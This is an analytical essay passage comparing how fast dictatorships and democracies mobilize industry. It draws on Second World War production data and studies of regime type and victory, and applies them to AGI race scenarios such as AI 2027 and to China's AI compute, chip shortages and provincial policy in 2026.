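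An argument by elimination can also go wrong by leaving out a cause. Harrison does not try to rule out the effect of invasion on how hard people worked and how much civilian production they were willing to give up. The mix of weapons may have mattered too, because Germany put far more of its effort into aircraft and ships, which take longer to design and build than rifles or mortars.

The two sets of findings fit together best if the countries differed mainly in when they adopted mass production and how widely they used it. Soviet arms factories began adopting it in the mid-1930s and applied it to most major weapons. Germany organized its largest bomber programme along similar lines in 1938 but kept far more types of weapon in production until 1944. This explanation depends on industrial policy over a decade, so it is little help in judging how quickly a dictator can get results from a new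 order.

### Do democracies win more wars?

Political scientists have looked for the effects of regime type in much larger samples. Many use the Correlates of War, a list of wars since 1815, along with the POLITY index, which scores governments from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Researchers usually count a government that scores at least 6 as a democracy.

In *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), Lake argued that autocratic governments use their power to extract income from their societies, which makes their economies poorer. Democracies, he argued, can devote more resources to security because they have more wealth and public support. Desch applied Lake's method to updated data and found that democracies had won 23 of 28 wars, or 82 per cent, not counting three draws. If each war were a coin toss, a record at least this good would occur about once in 2,200 tries. In Lake's own statistical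 model, a rise in the democracy score from 5 to 10 more than doubled the odds of victory.

Reiter and Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), agree that democracies win about 80 per cent of their wars, but explain it differently. They argue that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because defeat could cost them their office, and that soldiers from democratic societies fight better. Their main sample has 197 observations, each a country in a war or a phase of one. In Desch's simplest model of their data, which ignores all other influences, the chance of winning is:

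P(win) = Φ(0.141 + 0.0359 × D)

D is the democracy score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of victory is 41 per cent for the most autocratic state (D = −10) and 69 per cent for the most democratic (D = 10).

Desch argues that many of these wars are unfair tests. Lake's data treat the Second World War as one democratic victory, although about 85 per cent of the German army was on the eastern front for most of the war. Soviet arms production in 1942 therefore helps to raise the success rate of democracies. Desch also excludes wars in which one side had much more at stake or was more than twice as strong on two of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population.

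Of 75 wars, he considers only 21 fair. The more democratic side won 12 of them and lost 9. A result at least this good for democracy would happen by chance about one time in three. Only nine of the fair wars involved a clearly democratic state, and democracies won six of those.

Lake's theory holds that democracies win because they have more resources, so when Desch excludes uneven wars, he removes many of the wars in which Lake's mechanism would operate. The exclusion is reasonable if wealth is unrelated to democracy. Desch replies that no one has shown that democracy causes wealth, and that there is more evidence that wealth causes democracy.

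The smaller sample also makes his statistical result less damaging than it first appears. When he corrects the data and keeps only the fair tests, the effect of democracy is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate hardly changes, from 0.0359 to 0.0364. The uncertainty grows because the number of observations falls from 197 to 34. The fair cases are too few to settle whether democracy has an effect.

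Desch also calculates that democracy matters much less than terrain or military power in a fuller model of Reiter and Stam's data. For a state that starts a war, one additional point on the democracy scale adds about 2.7 percentage points to the chance of victory. But the scale has 21 points, and by the same rough measure ten points would add 27 percentage points. Comparing the effects of one unit of democracy and one unit of terrain is not very informative unless the units are comparable.

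### Do democracies try harder?

Studies of wartime effort bear more directly on mobilization than studies of victory do. In 1999, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built a formal model in which leaders with large "winning coalitions", the groups whose support keeps them in office, put more additional resources into a war. Suppose a leader can spend 100 million on either gifts to supporters or the war, and the extra military spending would be worth 500 to each supporter by improving the chance of victory. A coalition of 1,000 would prefer the gifts, which would be worth 100,000 to each member. A coalition of 10 million would prefer the war spending, because each member's gift would be worth only 10.

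The model shows that the argument is consistent, but whether governments behave this way has to be tested separately. In *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory*, Goldsmith (2007) found that democracies have lower defence burdens and proportionately fewer soldiers than other states in peacetime, but make a greater defence effort in wartime. This supports the model's prediction but not its explanation. When he separated the components of democracy, political competition was the main influence, and he found little evidence that large winning coalitions had the predicted effect.

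The Second World War does not fit this average well. In 1943, both dictatorships devoted larger shares of their national income to the war than Britain or the United States did. Goldsmith's result applies when other things are equal, but the two dictatorships were fighting an enormous land war against each other. An older study by Kugler and Domke, which Desch considers the best available on the subject, found that politically capable governments of every type could extract vast resources in wartime.

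A country's war effort can also be measured by the lives it loses. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, examined deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer. They argue that leaders who answer to voters are under strong pressure to limit casualties. Leaders can do this by using more equipment and fewer soldiers, which might make democracies invest more in arms production, but death counts don't measure how quickly they did so.

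None of these studies measures the speed of mobilization. Lake, Reiter and Stam, and Desch look at who won. Goldsmith measures effort, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict it, and Valentino and colleagues measure its human cost. A country can win or spend heavily after a slow start. Von Hagen Jamar (2017) comes somewhat closer, finding that in the long nineteenth century democracies' military spending responded in proportion to foreign threats, while autocracies' responded less. That finding concerns the decision to arm, not how long factories took to carry it out.

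### Italy, Japan and Russia

Other authoritarian states also show that the form of government predicts little on its own. Italy shifted less of its national income to the war than the other major powers and got little help from its alliance with Germany. Both governments could give orders at home, but Harrison and Voth note that they failed to integrate their war economies because neither could coerce the other, while Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a large scale.

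Japan made its largest shift of resources into the war only after 1942, when the war was going badly, which suggests that danger drove the shift more than dictatorship did. Some regimes, including Japan's, also fit awkwardly into the statistics. Desch's 12 fair victories for the "more democratic" side include Japan's over China in 1894–95 and 1931–33 and over Imperial Russia in 1904–05.

Imperial Russia was an autocracy too, but it could not keep its towns fed in the First World War. Harrison writes that in 1916–17 the amount of food reaching the market fell far more than sown area or harvest yields. The Soviet state avoided a repeat by taking grain from the farms by force. Harrison believes some compulsion was necessary, but that a milder system than Stalin's collective farms would have been enough. Two autocracies in the same country therefore had very different results, depending on whether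 they could control the food supply.

A more recent comparison is between Russia's output of artillery shells and that of Europe and the United States since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Total output alone would not show which side converted its industry faster. Russia chose when to invade and has been supplying its own army in battle, while the Western countries have been making shells for Ukraine and for their own stocks. A total that includes refurbished old shells would also overstate the growth of production, as repaired equipment did in the German armaments index. A fair comparison would count only new shells of similar calibres, measure the time from each government's first large order, and allow for shell factories that either side had kept in reserve, since reopening a plant is much quicker than building one.

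### Too few wars and too many differences

Total wars between industrial powers are rare, and the countries that fought them differed in many ways at once. The United States was a rich democracy, far from the fighting and barely armed in 1939, while the Soviet Union was a poor dictatorship, heavily armed and under invasion. Estimating the separate effects of government, income, threat and earlier rearmament would require at least five countries even with perfect data, and far more with real data, but Harrison's comparison of production curves covers only four.

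Larger samples do not entirely solve the problem, because the same countries appear repeatedly. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 per cent of the cases involving the most democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data, and 75 per cent of those states' victories. Desch suggests that conditions such as wealth and secure borders may produce both democracy and military success. Britain won 35 of its roughly 43 wars since 1648, many of them long before it was a democracy, while France won 18 of 31. These records fit his suggestion, but two countries are too few to establish it.

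States also choose many of their wars. If Reiter and Stam are right that democracies start only wars they expect to win, the victories of democracies may reflect good judgement about opponents more than an ability to mobilize. An aggressor with any form of government can also arm before it attacks, as Germany did, which makes its wartime increase in production look smaller.

Comparing countries that were attacked by surprise avoids part of this problem, because the victim does not choose the date. The Soviet Union and the United States were both attacked this way in 1941, so they are perhaps the closest to a matched pair. But the Soviet Union was much closer to its peak munitions output than the United States was when each was attacked. It then lost much of its industry to an invading army, while the United States lost almost none.

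## What AGI scenarios assume about China, and how far the wartime cases support it

Writers on AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, disagree about how much speed China gains from its political system. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely read scenarios, China gains very little. Two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at almost everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the story guesswork and trust the part up to the end of 2026 more than the rest.

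### Centralization in *AI 2027*

In mid-2026, China is behind in the AI race, with about 12 per cent of the world's compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) and models that trail the best by about six months. The General Secretary of the Communist Party has long distrusted software companies, but he now commits to a national AI push. China's leading AI companies immediately start sharing ideas, and over the next year their best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

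Even in this story, the central order has limits. Some companies keep part of the new chips because they had ordered them for other purposes and do not want to give them all up. Half of the country's compute stays outside the national effort, much of it running services such as recommendation algorithms. The zone has enough power for the largest single cluster of AI chips in the world, but getting the chips will take at least another year.

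The AI Futures Project's short summary of its scenario makes China look more centralized than the full text does. In the summary, all new chips go to the zone, which holds 10 per cent of the world's compute. The full text gives China as a whole 10 per cent in August 2027 and puts 60 per cent of that in the zone, or about 6 per cent of the world total.

The United States centralizes too. In August 2027 its officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In one of the two endings, the President uses it in November to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The table converts the scenario's figures into shares of each country's own compute.

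| Leading project | Share before | Share after | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent (China) | Almost 50% in mid-2026 | About 75% in August 2027 | About a year |
| OpenBrain (United States) | 29% in August 2027 | 71% in November 2027 | About three months |

On these figures, the democracy centralizes faster once it decides to, and it moves three times as much compute as China has in total. China acts more than a year earlier, but it has more reason to because it is behind. The American transfer happens in only one of the scenario's two endings, and it rests on the generous assumption that the rival companies' leaders will accept token payments and not sue if they get a place in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that resistance from them would make the transfer "a huge political and legal nightmare".

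In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe centralization as China's "only advantage" as of August 2027. It does not make up for the shortage of chips, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, advances at half the pace of its American rival OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute. Concentrating everything in one place makes it easier to protect, but also creates a single point of failure that American cyberattacks could target. The scenario therefore assumes only a weak version of the claim that dictatorships mobilize faster. China pools its resources earlier, but nothing in the scenario suggests that it converts factories faster than the United States.

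### The Second World War in the scenario

Factories become important in 2028. In both endings, the United States and China create special economic zones where they waive red tape and AI directs the construction of factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the Second World War as a precedent, when "the United States and many other countries" switched car factories to planes and tanks. They expect conversion to go about five times faster than it did in the war, because a million superintelligences would track every supplier and tell each worker by phone or camera what to install where. Their estimate does not depend on the form of government.

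On the American side, mobilization relies largely on money. OpenBrain has become so valuable that it can buy the car factories it needs with a fraction of a per cent of its shares. Factory owners are keen to sell or form partnerships, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and high pay attracts workers.

The wartime figures allow a rough check of the timetable. On Harrison's curves, war production rose from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling in 2.4 years in the United States and 3.3 years in the Soviet Union. At five times the speed, the same rise would take about six months in the United States and eight in the Soviet Union. In one ending, OpenBrain starts converting car factories in February 2028 and expects to produce a million robots a month by the middle of the year. That roughly fits the American figure. The same acceleration would shrink the gap between the two countries from eleven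 months to about two.

The factor of five is much less certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a reasonable guess. They mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, but discount it heavily. The example is also a single case from a private company in a democracy, and filling a building with finished chips is simpler than making a new product.

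German company audits give some support to the idea that better management saves time, since Junkers reorganized its work so that untrained people could do it. But Germany also needed years of investment in machine tools, and instructions given by phone cannot replace a missing machine. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the bottleneck in 2028 would be physical.

### Bolder claims about China's speed

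Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "if there's one thing China can do better than the US it's building stuff". His argument runs as follows:

1. The largest AI clusters will need about 100 gigawatts of power.
2. The main constraint on building them will be "industrial mobilization" rather than chips.
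3. In ten years, China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects spent years waiting for permits.
4. China may therefore be able to build larger clusters than the United States.

This argument is mostly about permits and construction. Centralized rule may make permits easier to get, but a democracy can also relax its rules, as the United States does in *AI 2027*. The second step, Aschenbrenner's claim that the chips China could already make would be good enough, has become less plausible since he made it. He acknowledged it was unclear how many China could produce.

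By May 2026, China's shortage of chips looked like the tighter constraint. *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China by the American AI company Anthropic, cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The projection relies on the two companies' product plans and leaves out other chipmakers on both sides. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies have excellent researchers and abundant cheap energy, but too few chips.

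Anthropic blames this shortage on export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese government had launched large programmes for its chip industry years before the controls began, but Anthropic writes that Chinese AI labs and chipmakers "remain stymied". If that is right, China is a recent case of a centralized state that spent heavily for years but could not speed up an industry that depended on foreign machines.

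Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in presenting them as effective. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, challenges seven of the paper's assumptions. The first is that events in the next two years will decide the competition. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but the company's new paper is about 2028. If the date keeps moving, China will have more time to build its own chip industry, but a few months saved by a quick decision will matter less.

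The research organization Forethought comes closest to the general assumption. In its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes "might have a structural advantage" in an industrial explosion, a period when AI and robots build factories at an accelerating rate. They also ask whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one.

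One AGI scenario divides an explosion in industrial output into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines build more machines without human labor, and in the third, they build things atom by atom. The wartime cases are relevant mainly to the first phase, because the later two would no longer depend on hiring, training and feeding a workforce.

### China in the summer of 2026

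By the summer of 2026, China resembled the scenario in some ways but showed little sign of a single national AGI project. The most detailed account is *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in the summer issue of American Affairs. The table combines it with Anthropic's estimate of the gap between the two countries.

| | *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | China by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance behind the United States | About six months | At least several months |
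| Main weakness | Too few advanced chips | Too few advanced chips |
| National goal | Catch up in the race to AGI | Spread AI through the economy, with no single strategy for developing it |
| Location of new compute | Mostly one zone | Eight planned national hubs with ten clusters, plus data centres in South-East Asia |
| AI companies | Starting to merge under one leader | Separate firms that cities compete to attract |

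In August 2025, China's central government published a plan for the "deep integration" of AI in six areas, with targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI more than fifty times. The central government leaves most of the details to local officials, who can earn promotion by achieving visible results in the sectors it favours.

Funding works in a similar way. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) requires provinces to contribute their own money. Cities also issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou offers up to $1.1 million. These governments are competing for companies, much as American states do with tax breaks, rather than simply carrying out orders.

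The competition also causes duplication. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Germany's regional party bosses slowed wartime mobilization by protecting the workers and factories in their districts, whereas China's problem is that too many local governments pursue the same national priority at once.

Guizhou, a poor mountainous province, used cheap hydroelectric power to attract more than 50 data centres. American Affairs says in one passage that central planning forced western provinces into such specialization, and in another that the successful provinces received no instructions about their role. Both may be partly true, because the government could have placed its hubs where cheap power was already available.

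Guizhou also shows that power can be easier to supply than chips. A new substation in one of its districts will add four gigawatts, as much as the zone in *AI 2027* uses in August 2027. But *American Affairs* puts the whole province's AI compute at the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a standard. That is about a quarter of the compute at one American data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The fictional zone has the equivalent of two million H100s by February 2027, more than 40 times as many as Guizhou, though Guizhou is only one of China's computing hubs.

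None of this rules out the scenario's later events. Its companies do not finish merging until 2027, a secret programme might not be visible from outside, and American Affairs reports signs that party officials are taking superintelligence more seriously. But the article praises China's coordination and favours more of it in the United States, so its account of local rivalry and duplication is fairly credible.

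### Which delays an order can shorten

A central order can save the most time when the government is choosing a goal or reassigning existing resources. The day after the decree on Kharkov's tank plants, Soviet officials issued detailed orders for most of them. The Chinese government could probably reassign data centres, electricity and land quickly too. But a dictator can also cause delay, as Stalin did with the Kirov works. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary avoids a big AI push until China is already behind.

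Merging rival companies takes longer. The closest wartime parallel to DeepCent is Junkers. Its competitors resented taking its orders in the Ju 88 programme, which needed more than three years to run smoothly. AI companies should be able to share ideas faster than aircraft makers could, because an algorithm can be copied in seconds without retooling a factory, but making their different chips and software work together would still take time.

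An order can also waive permits for new plants and power lines. American Affairs reports that permits and grid connections for large data centres in the United States can take up to a decade. American companies have responded partly by generating their own power off the grid, which can shorten the delay. China has its own red tape, including registries of companies' proprietary data and standards that can require months of paperwork from small developers.

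Once construction starts, a decree helps much less. It can give a project priority for steel, transformers or skilled workers, but other projects then have to wait, as they did when Speer allocated extra steel to tanks. Staff at new plants also need time to learn. At the Ju 88 factories, the hours needed to build each aircraft fell over a period of years, and staff at a chip factory have to learn how to reduce the number of faulty chips.

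Beijing has the least power over foreign companies, which it cannot order to sell advanced chips or the machines that make them. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and according to Anthropic it also struggles to produce fast memory chips in large numbers. Even in *AI 2027*, 47 per cent of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026 comes from smuggled or legally imported foreign chips.

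Nazi Germany faced a similar problem with raw materials. Its expensive programmes to replace imports produced synthetic fuel and rubber, but it still depended on Swedish iron ore. This suggests that a determined state can replace some imports, but only over several years and at a high cost.

The conditions in the wartime countries also differed from China's in ways that affect more than one of these delays.

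| Condition | Soviet Union, 1941–42 | Germany, 1939–42 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Invaded | Started the war | At peace |
| Ownership of the key firms | State | Mostly private | Many private AI and technology firms |
| Foreign supplies | Growing Allied aid | Blockade, offset partly by plunder | Large foreign trade, but controls on advanced chips |
| Existing industry | Large arms industry | Large arms and machinery industries | Leading makers of batteries, vehicles and drones, but weak in advanced chips |
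| Product | Standard weapons in large numbers | Many types of weapon | AI systems and robots that change quickly |

Peace would help China because the country would not have to move factories or replace lost territory. But peace would make sacrifices on the Soviet scale much harder to demand, because people would have far less to fear from losing a technology race than the Soviets had from losing the war against Germany.

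China's mix of private firms and state direction resembles wartime Germany's economy more than the Soviet Union's. Its compute vouchers and investment funds reduce the risk to companies, much as German state money for arms factories did. Such incentives can work well, but Britain used them too, so they are not a distinctive strength of dictatorship.

Global supply chains make the outcome of a sudden emergency harder to predict. In *AI 2027*, some Chinese officials want to blockade or invade Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Either move could slow the United States more than any government order could speed up Chinese industry. It could also cut China off from imports it needs, so the result would depend on stocks and trade routes as much as on how well each country can convert its factories.

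### What a five-month head start is worth

Suppose a country needs 36 months to build up an industry after its government gives the order. If the government takes six months to decide, the whole process takes 42 months. If it decides in one month, the total is 37 months, or 12 per cent less. The slower government could make up the difference by completing the work in 31 months.

The value of a quick decision depends heavily on how long the building takes. The table adds two invented cases, one where a chip shortage stretches the build-up to five years and one where AI makes it five times faster.

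| Length of build-up | Total with a six-month decision | Total with a one-month decision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months (chip shortage) | 66 months | 61 months | 8% |
| 36 months | 42 months | 37 months | 12% |
| 7.2 months (five times faster) | 13.2 months | 8.2 months | 38% |

An early decision also matters more if the contest ends before the build-up is complete. Suppose output rises in a straight line from zero to its full level over 36 months. Two years after the starting point, the faster country has been building for 23 months and has reached 64 per cent of full output, against 18 months and 50 per cent for the slower one. Total production during the build-up grows with the square of the building time, so the faster country has produced 63 per cent more (23² ÷ 18² = 1.63). By month 42, when the slower country reaches full output, this lead has fallen to 28 per cent.

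If AI made construction much faster but didn't speed up politics, legislatures and courts would account for a larger share of the total time, and a government that could ignore them would have a larger advantage than in the Second World War. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, both countries waive red tape, which largely removes this advantage. AI advisers might also help democratic governments decide faster, though they could not make legislators agree.

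The example probably exaggerates how much a slow government holds back industry, because it assumes that nobody builds anything until the order arrives. American war production grew most of the way to its peak before the government had settled who was in charge of it, and American technology companies have built huge data centres without waiting for a national plan. Political delay slows a project much more when the project needs a permit or public money than when a company can start on its own.

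### The best case for China and the reply

The case for a Chinese advantage is strongest in industries that China already leads. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes Chinese firms as competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy, commercial drones, high-speed rail and consumer electronics. These industries have many of the skills and suppliers needed to build robots. Shenzhen alone has more than 57,000 robotics-related enterprises, according to American Affairs.

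In this respect, China looks more like the Soviet Union in 1942, which was expanding an existing industry rather than creating one. If an American company built AGI first and China then copied or stole it, as China steals an earlier model in *AI 2027*, the United States could lose much of its lead in software. China might then gain more from its factories and electricity than the United States gained from being first. Fast permits and quick decisions would add to that advantage.

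If China built robots faster than the United States, its existing factories could explain the result even if its form of government made no difference. Chinese firms took years to become leaders in batteries and drones, and they did so in competition with one another. The wartime United States also had a large industrial base, and it raised output faster than either dictatorship despite weak central control.

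Central planning also works less well when products and methods keep changing. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners' main difficulty was gathering local knowledge, not processing data (IMF 2025). Soviet planners could manage standardized work, but they struggled when technology was uncertain and they had no benchmark for judging a factory's performance. During the war, the Soviet Union mostly had to make large numbers of weapons it already knew how to make. Planning the production of robots whose designs changed every few months would be harder.

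China's recent record weakens any claim that its system cannot cope with new technology. Chatham House notes that in 2025 the country entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index for the first time, ahead of Germany and Japan. But much of China's economy relies on competing firms and local governments, so this success does not show that a single national plan would work as well.

Superintelligence might solve part of Hayek's problem. In *AI 2027*, AI watches factory workers through cameras and keeps in constant contact with suppliers, which would give planners far more local information than Soviet officials had. One commenter on Forethought's episode points out that an AI might work out what materials a chair requires without asking a carpenter, but would still have trouble finding out what people want or what pay they would accept.

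People may also have reasons to hide what they know. Junkers apparently hid its cost savings, and a Chinese province competing for national money could exaggerate its results. Cameras and better data would make both harder, but American companies could use them too.
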